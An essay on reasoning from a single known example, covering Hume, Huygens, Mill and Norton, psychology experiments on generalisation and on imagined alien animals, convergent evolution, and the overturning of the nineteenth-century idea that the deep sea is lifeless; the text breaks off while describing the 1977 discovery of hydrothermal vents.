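# Reasoning from one example: anthropocentrism and the limits of imagination in speculative science

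## Drawing conclusions from a single known example

Single-example inference means drawing a general conclusion about a kind of thing from its only known instance. Philosophers and astrobiologists also call this the N=1 problem, where N is the number of cases in a sample. It arises in questions about life on other planets, other technological civilisations and minds unlike human ones, because Earth and humanity are the only familiar cases. Long before anyone could look for a second case, people disagreed about how strong a conclusion one case could support.

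In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), a character named Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a great machine. Machines come from minds, and similar effects have similar causes, so the cause of the world must resemble a human mind, though a far larger one. Philo, the sceptic of the dialogue, asks why anyone should make thought "the model of the whole universe". Thought is one cause in nature among many, alongside heat, cold and attraction, and people have seen it at work only on this planet. Philo suspects that people single out thought because it is their own. He compares Cleanthes to a peasant who takes the running of his household as the rule for governing kingdoms.

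Philo accepts generalising from experience, but he thinks it supports a conclusion less strongly the less alike the cases are. Without experience, he says, a man would have no reason to prefer one account of the world to another. Having found that blood circulates in some people, nobody doubts that it circulates in the next person. Reasoning from frogs and fishes to humans gives a strong presumption, but reasoning from the blood of animals to the sap of plants gives a much weaker one, and the people who drew that conclusion turned out to be wrong. Philo thinks this kind of reasoning can't be extended to the universe, because it has no parallel and nobody has watched other universes form. When Cleanthes objects that the same complaint would have ruled out Copernicus's theory, since nobody had seen other earths move, Philo answers that astronomers had seen other earths, namely the Moon, Venus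 and the rest of the planets.

The Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens had been far more hopeful in *The Celestial Worlds Discover'd*, the English version of his *Cosmotheoros* (1698). He argued that a man who had seen the heart, stomach, liver, lungs and guts of a dissected dog could not reasonably doubt that an ox or a hog had the same arrangement of parts, even if he had never seen one opened. Huygens used this method throughout the book, reasoning from Earth to the planets we cannot reach. He added that if we fully understood one of Jupiter's moons, we would at once conclude the same of the others.

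The inference from the dog is sound, since oxen and hogs do have those organs. The inference about the moons would have failed, because Io is covered in active volcanoes and its neighbour Europa in ice. The two arguments have the same form, so something else must make the first one good.

### When one instance is enough

John Stuart Mill used such pairs to pose a general puzzle in *A System of Logic* (1843). When a chemist announces the properties of a new substance, other people accept on the strength of one experiment that every sample has them, and ask for a repetition only if they doubt the chemist's care. But however many black crows people had seen, they would still believe a reliable witness who said he had caught and examined a grey one. Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to support a general conclusion when, in other cases, countless instances are not. He thought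 that whoever could answer this had solved the problem of induction, which is how observed cases support conclusions about unobserved ones.

In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), the philosopher of science John Norton compares two inferences of the same form. One concludes that all samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C because some do, and the other concludes that all samples of wax melt at 91 °C because some do. Chemistry books routinely rely on the first kind of inference, but the second is weak. Norton attributes the difference to a fact about the materials. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a common name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. The rule for elements has exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several solid forms with different melting points. By the same reasoning, one blue bird does not establish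 the colour of its species, because in many species males and females, or young and old, differ in colour.

Norton argues that a rule such as "generalise from one case only when the kind is uniform" is empty until someone explains what "uniform" means, which nobody can do without going back to particular facts about bismuth or wax. Those facts also determine which features carry over. For example, a sample of bismuth is a good guide to the melting point of other samples, but not to their shape. Norton (2025) restates the argument in *The Material Theory of Induction* and adds that these background facts also need support from experience.

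A conclusion drawn from one sample of bismuth also rests on long experience with other elements. Mill's own examples work the same way. Europeans believed that all swans were white until they met black ones, yet Mill remarks that most people would still be right to dismiss Pliny's tale of men whose heads grow beneath their shoulders. Experience shows that birds of one kind often vary in colour, while animals of one kind hardly ever vary in the position of their heads. Biologists facing the N=1 problem have no such experience of life in general. They know a great deal about how species on Earth differ from one another but nothing about how life differs from planet to planet.

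Huygens considered the objection that nature tends toward variety and may have filled the planets with creatures unlike anything on Earth. He thought the animals of America were some evidence against it. God could have made them nothing like those of Europe, yet they have feet, wings, hearts and lungs of the same pattern and reproduce in the same ways. He concluded that distance alone does not make living things very different.

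Huygens's argument has some force against the claim that distant creatures *must* be alien, but it fails as evidence about other planets. Huygens could not have known that all known life on Earth descends from one common ancestor. In *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life* (2019), the philosopher Carol Cleland concludes that life on Earth is therefore a single example, from which nobody can safely generalise to all life. The jaguar and the lion resemble each other because they are related, so finding similar animals on a second continent did not give Huygens a second example.

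### An experiment with invented kinds

Ordinary people seem to grasp Mill's distinction in practice. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) asked 46 psychology students at the University of Michigan, most of whom had never taken a statistics course, to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. The students read about a bird called the shreeble, which was blue and nested in a eucalyptus tree; a man of the Barratos tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese; and a rare element, floridium, which burned with a green flame and conducted electricity. Depending on the questionnaire, they learned of 1, 3 or 20 specimens, all with the same property. They estimated what percentage of all shreebles, Barratos men or floridium samples on the island would share it, and gave their reasons.

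Students given a single piece of floridium most often estimated that 100% of samples would burn green or conduct electricity. They also most often estimated 100% for brown skin from one Barratos man. They were more cautious about the colour of the shreeble, a bird, and about obesity, and gave lower estimates from 20 blue shreebles or 20 obese men than from one piece of floridium. The number of specimens made a clear difference only for obesity. Its effect for the bird's colour was weaker and statistically uncertain.

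The students' reasons were consistent with their estimates. The table shows how many students explained their answer by saying that such things are all alike, how many said that they vary, and what each group estimated. The remaining students gave other reasons, many of which only restated their answer.

| Property | Said the kind is uniform | Said the kind varies |
|---|---|---|
| Floridium conducts electricity | 31 students (98%) | 8 students (82%) |
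| Floridium burns green | 31 students (97%) | 6 students (82%) |
| Barratos men are brown-skinned | 31 students (98%) | 8 students (80%) |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus | 8 students (96%) | 19 students (78%) |
| Shreebles are blue | 6 students (95%) | 22 students (75%) |
| Barratos men are obese | 5 students (79%) | 31 students (53%) |

Nisbett and colleagues quote Mill's question and take beliefs about uniformity to be a large part of the answer. Their answer is close to Norton's, but they measured what people *believe* about a kind, while Norton is concerned with what is true of it. The students were reasonable given their beliefs, but the experiment did not test those beliefs. Floridium and shreebles do not exist, so no estimate could be right or wrong.

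Beliefs about how uniform a kind of thing is may reflect unfamiliarity with it. Quattrone and Jones (1980) showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of one student making a choice, such as whether to wait alone or in company, and asked how 100 others had chosen. The viewers generalised more from the one student when they thought he came from the rival university. Nisbett and colleagues repeated the comparison with Michigan and Ohio State and found a difference of similar size, though in their smaller sample it was only marginally significant. People know how varied their own group is and can easily imagine that strangers are all alike. If that holds more widely, a kind of thing may look uniform simply because nobody has met many of its members, as is normally the case when someone reasons from one example.

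### Anthropocentrism, anthropomorphism and chauvinism

When the single example is humanity or its home, three words describe the ways in which it can distort a conclusion.

Anthropocentrism means treating humans, or what is familiar to them, as the standard for describing or judging other things. Huygens judges the planets by this standard when he argues that they must have rational inhabitants. Without such inhabitants, he says, the Earth would have too great an advantage, because no abundance of trees, herbs or metals on Jupiter could make up for the lack of "so noble an animal" as man.

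Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that is not human. In *Imagining the Alien*, the astronomer S. G. Djorgovski (2025) points out that gods have tended to look and dress like their worshippers and to share their technology and ignorance of nature. Anthropomorphism can result from anthropocentrism, but anthropocentrism can also occur without it. For example, someone who calls a planet barren because humans could not breathe there is judging it by a human standard but not attributing human traits to it.

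Astrobiologists use "chauvinism" to mean the assumption that all life or intelligence must share some feature of the known example. One version is the assumption that intelligent life will arise only around class G stars like the Sun. Carl Sagan objected that smaller, cooler stars are far more numerous and last longer, which allows more time for intelligence to evolve.

All these examples involve expecting too much likeness. Expecting too little is just as old a mistake. Medieval scholastic philosophers taught that the heavens consist of a substance that never changes or decays, quite unlike the matter of the Earth. They judged by what they could see from Earth, where nearby things rot and crumble but the stars appear not to. According to Hume, Galileo had to remove this supposed difference before astronomers could apply arguments about one body to the other. Galileo did this by comparing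 the Moon with the Earth in its round shape, its darkness when unlit, its density and its uneven surface. Hume's list of likenesses also includes a division of the Moon into solid and liquid, but the dark lunar "seas" are plains of old lava, so correcting for too little likeness can lead to assuming too much.

Philo is not entirely consistent here. He reasonably argues that, because nature varies so much on Earth, nobody has grounds to believe that the inhabitants of other planets think. But he then remarks that we may well suppose thought to be confined to "this narrow corner". He has no grounds for that either, since a lack of evidence that others are like us is not evidence that they are different.

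### Whether the known case is typical

People with only one example often assume that it is typical. The mediocrity principle applies this assumption to our own case unless there is evidence against it. The principle owes much of its appeal to Copernicus, whose theory made the Earth one planet among several, and some writers call it the Copernican principle. Huygens relied on it openly. He argued that since the planets resemble the Earth in being round, rotating and getting their light from the Sun, nothing is more probable than that they also have inhabitants. Djorgovski applies the principle more generally, finding it reasonable to propose, in the spirit of Copernicus, that life began on many planets and went on to produce intelligence and technology.

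The principle does not specify which features of the case are supposed to be typical. Earth has one large moon, oceans and a particular history, and it cannot be average in everything, so anyone who calls it typical has to choose which features they mean. Djorgovski thinks it very unlikely that other civilisations announce themselves with twentieth-century radio equipment, so he does not extend the principle to human technology. Primordial Scoop's *Why searching for extraterrestrial life with a universal biosignature detection framework* (2021) raises the same difficulty for scientists who want a universal scheme for recognising signs of life, since it is unknown which features of Earth's life are representative.

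A second difficulty is the selection effect, a bias that arises when the way people come to observe cases limits which cases they can observe. Nisbett and colleagues quote an example from a fishing writer. The musky, a large North American game fish, tends to live in deep water, but anglers catch most of theirs in the shallows, partly because very few of them try anywhere else.

An angler who has caught one musky, in shallow water, and assumes that it is typical will conclude that muskies live in the shallows. But if everyone fishes in shallow water, he would have caught his fish there whether nine-tenths of all muskies lived in the shallows or only one-tenth, so the location of the catch is evidence only of where people fish. The assumption of mediocrity has misled him about where muskies live. The same fish may still be a good guide to how many fins a musky has, because the method of fishing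 does not favour any particular number of fins.

Catching a thousand more muskies from the shallows would not correct the angler's conclusion and would only make him more confident in it. This distinguishes a selection effect from a small sample. After ten days in London during which it drizzled only twice, a co-author of the 1983 paper long believed that reports of English rain were exaggerated. His sample was merely small, so a longer stay would have corrected him.

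Mill held that the absence of known exceptions supports a general conclusion only if we have reason to believe we would have found any exceptions that existed. Generalizing from Earth to life elsewhere fails this test badly. Everyone who has asked about life elsewhere lives on a planet with life, and would do so whether life arises on nearly every suitable planet or on one in a billion. The existence of life on Earth therefore does not, by itself, show that Earth is typical. Scientific American's *Life's Probability Problem* notes that attempts to derive a probability from it depend heavily on the assumptions used.

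### Possible, typical and necessary

Speculation about unknown worlds tends to confuse the claims that something can happen, that it usually happens and that it must happen. Huygens begins carefully, promising only "a probable guess". He then writes that plants on other planets probably have no better way to feed than by roots in the soil, "nay no other". He lists walking, flying, creeping and swimming as the ways animals move, and says he cannot conceive of any others. By the time he reaches reason and morality, he says that a different sort of justice on Jupiter or Mars is not even possible, though he has no more evidence than when he began.

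One example is enough to show that something is possible. Life on a rocky planet that circles a yellow star is possible because it has happened, and any theory that rules it out is wrong. But the example does not set the limits of what is possible. Huygens imagines a planet with an extra fluid between sea and air, ten times lighter than water and a hundred times heavier than air. The idea is good, but he drops it at once, partly because it would give animals no new way of moving and partly because "we have no such thing", a reason that would rule out everything Earth lacks.

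Someone reasoning from one known example may not fully know even that example. Huygens thought plants on Earth reproduced only by seed, though ferns and mosses reproduce by spores. His list of ways to move omits the jet of water that propels squid and cuttlefish, though he names the "ink-fish" among the sea animals a few pages later.

One example by itself shows very little about what is typical. If all members of the kind are alike in the relevant respect, as samples of bismuth are in their melting point, one example can show what is typical. If they may differ, but the way people found the example did not favour the feature in question, the example is weak evidence that the feature is not extremely rare. It is not clear that life on Earth meets either condition.

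Showing that a feature is necessary for life is harder still. All known organisms may share a feature because life cannot do without it, or because they inherited it from a common ancestor. Studying more of that ancestor's descendants does not show which explanation is correct. Carlos Mariscal and Leonore Fleming distinguish "life-as-it-could-be" from "life-as-it-must-be", and argue in *Why We Should Care About Universal Biology* (2018) that biology needs a theory of the second.

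The obvious way to tell an inherited feature from a necessary one would be to find a second, independent form of life. Without one, biologists can still derive some necessary features from a science that does not rest on a single example, an approach Mariscal (2015) defends in *Universal biology* against the view that nothing general follows from one biosphere. A spherical cell of radius *r* has a surface area of 4π*r*² and a volume of 4π*r*³/3, so its surface-to-volume ratio is 3/*r*, and doubling the radius halves this ratio. A cell that takes in what it needs through its surface, with no special means of transport, therefore cannot grow beyond a certain size in a given medium. Earth's cells illustrate this limit, but it follows from geometry, so Mariscal expects it to hold for cells anywhere.

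Mariscal goes further, arguing that all life must solve certain problems, such as resisting radiation, passing on its traits faithfully and regulating its energy. If these problems have only a few solutions, some of the same outcomes should appear wherever life does. The argument depends on the number of solutions being small, but according to Physics Today's *The laws of life*, scientists do not yet know how many ways there are to build a self-replicating system within the laws of physics.

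The absence of wheeled animals on Earth shows how much an argument of this type depends on its premises. One reason for their absence is that wheels cannot get over tall obstacles. Another is that an animal with wheels would need muscles and veins that could cope with a rotating part. On a planet of smooth, hard plains, the first reason would no longer apply, but the second still would for any animal with muscles and veins.

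## What people imagine when asked for an alien animal

People who reason about life elsewhere can consider only the possibilities that occur to them, and these may be few. Djorgovski contends that nearly all imagined aliens are copies of life on Earth or of human culture. In 1835 the newspaper *The Sun* ran a hoax series about life on the Moon, whose inhabitants were humans with fur and bat-like wings. The Martians in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* make war on Earth much as European empires did on other continents. Djorgovski suspects that people may imagine aliens this way because the human mind forms through experience of one planet, and that they may never be able to overcome this limit.

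Stories are weak evidence of what people are *able* to imagine, though. Wells made his Martians behave like imperialists because he was commenting on imperialism, and Djorgovski himself suggests that *Star Wars* is popular because people like what is familiar. He also names exceptions, including the novelists Stanisław Lem and Arthur C. Clarke. Psychologists have tested this more directly by asking students, who had no audience to please, to draw an animal from another planet.

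### Drawings of animals from other planets

In 1994 the American psychologist Thomas Ward asked students to draw animals that might live on a distant planet. They drew creatures with left-right symmetry, sense organs and limbs, even when he told them to use their wildest imagination. Ward used the term "structured imagination" for this tendency of newly invented things to keep the typical features of known members of their category. In a similar experiment, described in *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task* (Marsh, Ward and Landau, 1999), most of the creatures could move about, but few used jet propulsion or a propeller, though either would have been easy to include.

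The students may have thought that the experimenter wanted a recognisable animal. Ward and Sifonis (1997), in *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, told one group to make their creatures as wildly different from Earth's animals as they could. These students were just as likely as a group without this instruction to draw symmetrical creatures with standard senses and limbs. They mainly changed the number of sense organs and limbs. A third group could imagine any living thing, animal or not, and did not have to draw it at first. More of these students left out the standard senses and limbs, but 75% still included them.

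Ward's group later gave the task to 71 psychology students, asking them to imagine a planet very different from Earth. Of the creatures they drew, 99% had at least one standard sense organ, 97% had at least one standard limb, wing or fin, and 91% were symmetrical. In Japan, Birdsell (2019, *Creative Cognition*) found eyes on 88% of the creatures and legs on 72%. However, only 25 students completed his task, and his instructions told them to describe the animal's sense organs and appendages, so these figures show little about what they would have drawn unprompted. A fifth of the students chose unusual bodies, such as a balloon or a parasol, though one who drew a chocolate bar still gave it eyes, arms and legs.

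The pattern also persists when people combine familiar things. In *How to Build a Hybrid*, Shen and Gil (2023) gave art and design students pairs of words for familiar objects and asked them to draw a hybrid of each pair. In the 356 drawings, the hybrid tended to take its overall shape from one of the two objects. The students preferred the shape of the object that ranked higher on a scale from humans through dogs, cars and knives down to trees.

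### The path of least resistance

Ward explains these results by what he calls the path of least resistance. In his account, someone asked to invent an animal thinks of whichever one comes to mind most easily, such as a dog, rather than considering what animals in general need. They then give the new creature the dog's features, including its head, eyes and four legs, and alter some of them to suit the task. This saves effort because they don't have to design most of the creature from scratch.

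If Ward is right, people should model aliens on the animals they think of first. To test this, his group asked 30 students to write down the first 20 animals they could think of. The lists contained 147 different animals, and 28 students listed the cat. The 71 students who had drawn aliens wrote down what had influenced them, and 45 named at least one specific Earth animal. They named 32 different animals, 29 of which were also on the other students' lists.

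The researchers measured how accessible each animal was by dividing the number of students who listed it by its average position on their lists. An animal that 20 students listed, in fifth place on average, would score 20/5 = 4. The correlation between this score and the number of students who had used the animal as a model was 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.72 when the researchers left out humans. In similar experiments, the correlation was 0.77 for imaginary tools and 0.93 for imaginary fruit.

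Accessible animals might also be the most typical or familiar ones, so the group had other students rate the animals on six such qualities. How typical an animal was had almost no relationship to how often it was used as a model. Familiarity correlated with use at 0.47, but most of this correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for accessibility. Accessibility still correlated with use at 0.60 after they controlled for all six ratings together.

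A correlation alone does not show that accessibility causes the copying, but in other experiments researchers changed what came to mind. Marsh and colleagues report that when researchers showed students three example creatures, each with four legs, antennae and a tail, those features became much more common in the students' drawings, even though the instructions had forbidden copying.

The tool experiment also shows the last step, in which people alter their model. Ward's group told some students that the tool's users had no arms, legs or other appendages. These students relied on Earth tools about as often as the others (72% against 64%), but they changed how users would hold the tool. Only 23% gave it a handle, compared with 73% of the others, and 39% added a mouthpiece.

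Only one of the 30 students who listed animals included humans, yet 12 of the 71 who drew aliens said they had modeled them on a human, more than named any other animal. On Earth, people usually contrast humans with animals, which may be why they leave humans off such lists. When the contrast is between Earth and another planet, humans belong with cats and dogs. The researchers also consider that people may understand other animals largely by comparison with themselves, which would make the drawings fundamentally anthropocentric.

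The path of least resistance does not explain everything in the drawings. Students who named no specific Earth animal drew more original creatures, averaging 4.34 for originality on a seven-point scale against 3.18 for the others, but they were about as likely to include senses, limbs and symmetry. Some may have copied an animal without noticing, or they may not have had a particular animal in mind. Jern and Kemp (2013) propose in *A probabilistic account of exemplar and category generation* that people represent a category as a probability distribution over its possible members. Someone inventing an animal from such a distribution would usually give it eyes, because most animals they know have eyes.

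Dennis and Little (2017), in *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation*, object that the instructions in these experiments bring familiar examples to mind. They showed 113 students in Melbourne sets of four coloured blobs and asked them to draw another member of each set. Most often the students copied one of the four. People therefore also copy examples from unfamiliar categories, though copying is a sensible response when they have seen only four blobs.

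### Whether this is a limit or a habit

People may usually copy what they know and still be able to do something else. The best evidence for a fixed limit is that people copy even when they know exactly what to avoid. Marsh and colleagues taught students invented words for familiar things. The words for fruit, for example, all had one syllable, had three letters and ended in D. The students then had to make up more words without using any feature of the examples. Their words still tended to follow the same patterns, even in one experiment where they could list the features they were supposed to avoid.

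Marsh and colleagues also describe an experiment in which small groups suggested ways of improving their university and reducing traffic accidents. A week later, each person had to suggest ideas that nobody had offered before, and about 20% of these repeated ideas from the first session. When the researchers showed the same people a list of ideas and asked where each had come from, they seldom made such mistakes. They had the knowledge to avoid repeats but did not use it while inventing. The repeats look more like a failure to check than an inability to think of anything new.

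Telling people to be creative does little by itself to reduce their reliance on real examples. In Ward's fruit experiment, 66% of students with no special instructions relied on real fruit, as did 62% of those told to be as creative as possible. The figure fell to 48% among students told to use their wildest imagination and not to feel bound by what fruit is like on Earth.

Advice on how to begin works better. In three experiments from 2004, Ward and two colleagues encouraged some people to think of specific Earth animals and others to think about the planet's conditions and what living things need to survive. The second group imagined more novel creatures. In *The Effects of Domain Knowledge and Instructional Manipulation on Creative Idea Generation*, Hao (2010) made a similar comparison with 276 students of biology, sport and social science in Shanghai. Three raters scored each creature's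 originality from 1 to 7.

| Instruction | Originality | Had eyes | Had legs | Symmetrical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think of specific Earth animals | 3.20 | 78% | 67% | 90% |
| No special instruction | 3.66 | 70% | 68% | 86% |
| Think of what living things have in common | 4.19 | 58% | 59% | 86% |

The differences in originality and eyes were statistically reliable, but those in legs and symmetry were not. The instructions affected the biology students most. Among those told to think about what living things have in common, 31% drew eyes and 66% drew a symmetrical creature. Among those told to think of specific animals, 82% drew eyes and 86% drew a symmetrical creature, and their drawings were no more original than anyone else's. Each of these groups had only about 30 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a few words of instruction made a large difference, which is hard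 to reconcile with a fixed limit on what people can imagine.

Knowing more about life on Earth apparently helped these students imagine animals less like those on Earth. Even without special instructions, 46% of the biology students reported using general principles, compared with 13% of the sports students. Hao suggests that people who know a subject well organise it around principles, so they can recall those principles more easily.

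Thinking of specifics can sometimes help creativity. *Creativity and Memory*, an experiment published in *Psychological Science*, found that brief training in recalling the details of a recent event helped people think of unusual uses for common objects. But that task supplies the object, and the details may suggest a new use for it. When people have to invent an alien animal, thinking about the details of a dog mostly leads them to another doglike animal.

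### Picturing and describing

Someone drawing a creature has to get a definite shape from somewhere, while a description can leave the shape open. Saying that a creature must have some way of detecting changes around it doesn't mean it must have eyes. Descartes used the example of a thousand-sided polygon, which nobody can picture clearly enough to tell from one with 999 sides. It is still easy to calculate that its interior angles add up to (1,000 − 2) × 180 = 179,640 degrees.

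Djorgovski's suggestion that people may be unable to imagine truly alien beings could refer to either ability. The drawing experiments mainly concern picturing, and some of the fiction he admires succeeds by avoiding it. In Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the aliens never appear, only their black monoliths. In *Roadside Picnic*, by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, the aliens have gone, and people try to understand the technology they left behind. Readers learn some of what these beings can do, but not what they look like.

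There is some evidence that people give more imaginative answers when they put their ideas into words first. According to Dennis and Little, the third group in the 1997 experiment, which departed furthest from Earth's animals, described their creatures before drawing them. But they were also free to invent living things other than animals, so the order of the tasks may not be the reason. In the Melbourne experiment, which is a cleaner comparison, students who explained their thinking before and while they drew gave more imaginative answers than students who saw the same kinds of blobs but explained it afterwards.

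Abstract descriptions can be narrow too. Hao's instructions gave organs for ingesting food as an example of what living things have in common, but trees and mushrooms have none. Even so, a reader can object to an item on such a list, while someone drawing a four-legged alien may never notice the assumption that it has legs.

### Whether eyes and legs are good guesses

In all these experiments, a creature counts as more original the less it resembles an Earth animal, but a more original alien is not necessarily a more likely one. The students who drew eyes may have been right, because many features have evolved more than once on Earth, which biologists call convergent evolution. WFDD, an American radio station, gives the example of dolphins, sharks, tuna and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which separately evolved streamlined bodies and powerful tails. Octopuses and humans independently evolved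 similar camera-like eyes, and by one count eye-like organs have evolved at least 40 times.

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris infers that alien life will be largely familiar. In *Predicting extraterrestrials*, Conway Morris (2011) argues that there is no better place than Earth to start understanding alien biospheres, even for intelligence and consciousness. In a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, he reasoned that if the outcomes of evolution are predictable here, they should apply universally, like the results of any other science. He extended this argument to planets with much denser atmospheres or with oceans hundreds of kilometres deep. According to a later University of Cambridge announcement, he concluded that beings resembling humans should have evolved on other Earth-like planets.

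The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum also relies on convergence, as he told Quanta Magazine (2021), but he ties particular features to particular conditions. Penguin's summary of his book *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* traces the left-right symmetry of Earth's animals to the advantage of wriggling along a sea floor. Creatures that evolved in mid-air or in soupy tar, and had to be ready to move in any direction, might have no symmetry. Ward's students were imagining a planet very different from Earth, yet 91% drew symmetrical animals. Kershenbaum's reasoning supports that guess only for planets where animals evolved by moving along a surface.

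The theory of natural selection supports some predictions about aliens that do not depend on how often a feature has evolved. Natural selection occurs wherever things reproduce, differ in ways their offspring inherit, and have more or fewer offspring as a result. It is the only known process that produces complicated parts for survival and reproduction without a designer, so complex aliens have probably gone through it. On Earth, great increases in complexity came when units that had reproduced separately joined into larger ones, as cells did in animal bodies. These larger units last only if something keeps their members from competing with each other. Some biologists therefore expect complex aliens to consist of units within units, with some way of preventing such competition, but they cannot infer from this whether the aliens would have eyes or legs.

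Convergence on Earth also took place among relatives. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, points out that the animals that "independently" evolved eyes shared ancestors for about 3.5 billion years and have evolved apart for about 500 million. By the time they separated, they had already inherited the same basic biochemistry, the same proteins for detecting light and many of the same genes for building a body. Lineweaver compares them to inventors using the same tools and materials in one workshop. Heads appear on only one small branch of the tree of life, and neither plants nor fungi show any tendency to evolve them. He admits that the first heads may have prevented others from evolving, though this would be difficult to establish.

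Lineweaver mainly argues against the belief that evolution tends toward intelligence. Frank Drake, who carried out the first radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence in 1960, thought the growth of brains in the fossil record supported this belief. Lineweaver thinks people chose relative brain size as the measure because humans score highly on it. Plotting nose length relative to body size among the ancestors of elephants would show an equally impressive rise, but nobody concludes that evolution tends toward trunks. Most lineages that branched off from our own kept brains of about the same relative size. The brains of birds and dolphins did grow, but their ancestors already had heads and small brains. Lineweaver calls this evidence indirect, and he supports the search for extraterrestrial intelligence partly because he may be wrong.

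His percentage is a crude measure of independence, since much animal evolution happened in those last 500 million years. The inherited proteins and genes are a better reason for doubt. Forty origins of the eye are good evidence that eyes readily evolve among Earth's animals, but they all occurred in one biosphere. Huygens made a similar mistake when he counted the animals of America as a second example. Djorgovski adds that Earth's animals share an environment as well as ancestors.

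Still, some convergent features are safer guides than others. Streamlining reduces drag on a fast swimmer whatever its ancestry, so it should help wherever animals swim fast through something like water. Some kind of eye is a reasonable guess for an animal that moves in the light, because light can carry information about its surroundings on any planet. There is much less reason to expect two eyes above a mouth, in a head at the front of the body.

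## Two generalisations overturned by observation: the lifeless deep sea and the orderly planetary system

Nobody can yet check a guess about alien animals, but observers have checked two other conclusions that scientists drew from the only example they knew. Both were wrong, though in different ways. Nineteenth-century naturalists concluded from dredging in fairly shallow water that nothing lived in the deep sea, and twentieth-century astronomers concluded from the Solar System that giant planets orbit far from their stars.

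### The lifeless deep sea

In 1841 the naturalist Edward Forbes dredged the floor of the Aegean from HMS *Beacon*, a British ship surveying the Mediterranean. A dredge is a bag on a metal frame that a ship drags along the bottom. The deeper Forbes dredged, the fewer kinds of animal he brought up, and he reasoned that at some depth there must be none. *Deserts on the sea floor* (Anderson and Rice, 2006) calls this his azoic hypothesis, from the Greek for "without life".

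In *On the Depths of the Sea*, a lecture from 1869, Thomson describes how Forbes divided the sea into zones of depth, each with its own animals. Forbes thought that life became scarcer in the last zone, which began at 100 fathoms, and ceased at about 300 fathoms (550 metres). His deepest haul came from about 230 fathoms, so he had never sampled the depth at which he placed the end of life. The ocean is on average about 2,000 fathoms deep, so his conclusion covered most of the sea floor.

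A decline in animal life with depth does not show where life ends, or whether it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dredge brings up 80 kinds of animal at 100 fathoms and 40 at 200. If every further 100 fathoms removes another 40 kinds, none are left at 300, but if it halves the number, 20 remain at 300 and 10 at 400. Both rules fit the first two hauls, and only a deeper haul could show which rule, if either, holds.

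Forbes's observations were also misleading because of where and how he dredged. The eastern Mediterranean is poor in nutrients, so little food sinks to its floor, and fewer animals live there than at similar depths in the Atlantic. His dredge was a canvas bag that soon clogged with mud and stopped catching anything. His hauls therefore fail Mill's test for trusting an absence, since he might well have missed animals that were there.

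Naturalists had other reasons to believe him. Anderson and Rice write that the great pressure, cold and permanent darkness of the deep sea made the idea seem logical. *The life of oceans* (Oxford University Press) adds a comparison with mountains, where life thins out with height and then disappears.

The argument from pressure was anthropocentric because it relied on imagining a human body, with air in its chest, in the starfish's place. Thomson estimated that a man a mile down would bear the weight of about ten goods trains loaded with pig iron. But water hardly compresses, so even under 159 atmospheres it is barely denser than at the surface. An animal surrounded by water and filled with it feels no crushing load, because the pressure inside it matches the pressure outside.

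### Evidence on the sounding lines

Sailors had evidence against the hypothesis before Forbes proposed it. According to Oxford University Press, ships' sounding lines had occasionally brought up starfish and other animals from as deep as two kilometres. The first such reports came from captains with a reputation for tall stories or bad temper, while Forbes was charming and eloquent. Anderson and Rice say the hypothesis took 25 years to fall because scientists ignored observations that conflicted with their beliefs.

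Thomson gives a better reason for the scientists' doubts about life on the deep seabed. A starfish clinging to a sounding line might have caught hold of it on the way up, and naturalists could not yet rule out that some relatives of bottom-dwelling animals lived in open water. Deep mud was full of tiny shells, but the animals in them might have lived near the surface and sunk after death. In 1860 George Wallich, the surgeon and naturalist of HMS *Bulldog*, returned from sounding the Atlantic and argued that animals did live on the bottom. His evidence was again starfish on sounding lines, and most naturalists still favoured Forbes's view.

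These doubts were reasonable, but they should have led naturalists to dredge at great depths, and nobody outside Scandinavia did. Thomson explains that people accepted Forbes's conclusion without question because he had more experience than any other naturalist of his time and the conclusion was difficult to test.

The Norwegian zoologist G. O. Sars worked as a government commissioner of fisheries from 1864, which gave him the chance to dredge off the Lofoten Islands at 300 fathoms, the depth at which Forbes had predicted that life would run out. He found many animals there, including about 70 specimens of a stalked crinoid, a relative of the starfish, from a family that naturalists had known only from fossils.

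Thomson and his colleague William Carpenter then got the Royal Society to ask the Admiralty for a ship. Thomson wanted to settle the doubt about sounding lines by bringing up a quantity of the sea floor together with whatever lived in it. In the summer of 1868 they sailed north from Scotland in the gunboat *Lightning*. Bad weather limited them to nine days of dredging in nearly six weeks, four of them in deep water. One haul from 500 fathoms contained more than forty living glass sponges, whose fibres ran all through the mud. Because the sponges were rooted in the mud, they could not have grabbed the dredge on its way to the surface. Small clams, starfish and crustaceans had become tangled in sponges of this kind. The next summer Thomson dredged living animals from 2,435 fathoms in the Bay of Biscay.

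Even on the *Lightning*, the result depended on where the ship was. In a cold area near the Faroes, where the bottom was stones and coarse sand, Thomson and Carpenter found only a few scattered northern animals. If the weather had kept them there, they might have partly agreed with Forbes.

Thomson soon made a large generalisation of his own. The mud from the Atlantic floor closely resembled chalk, and he became convinced that Cretaceous chalk, the rock of England's white cliffs, was still forming there. He also thought it very likely that the great ocean basins had changed little since before the age of the dinosaurs. But the Atlantic did not exist then. It opened as the continents moved apart, a possibility he did not consider.

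### Animals that live on chemicals

After Thomson, biologists accepted that animals lived in the deep sea but assumed that all their food came from above. *The Importance*, a history from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, describes how they pictured this food supply before 1977. Microscopic plants grew in the sunlit water, animals ate them, and the remains of both drifted down to small creatures in the mud. Occasionally, a dead whale provided a much larger meal.

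In February 1977 the research ship *Knorr* was at the Galápagos Rift, a volcanic ridge in the eastern Pacific, where its scientists hoped to find hot springs on the sea floor. WHOI's *The Discovery of Hydrothermal Vents* recounts that the team of about thirty consisted of geologists, geochemists and geophysicists. There was no biologist aboard because nobody had expected to need one. A camera towed at a depth of 2,500 metres showed the team shimmering warm water and led them to foot-long clams and tube worms the size of a person.

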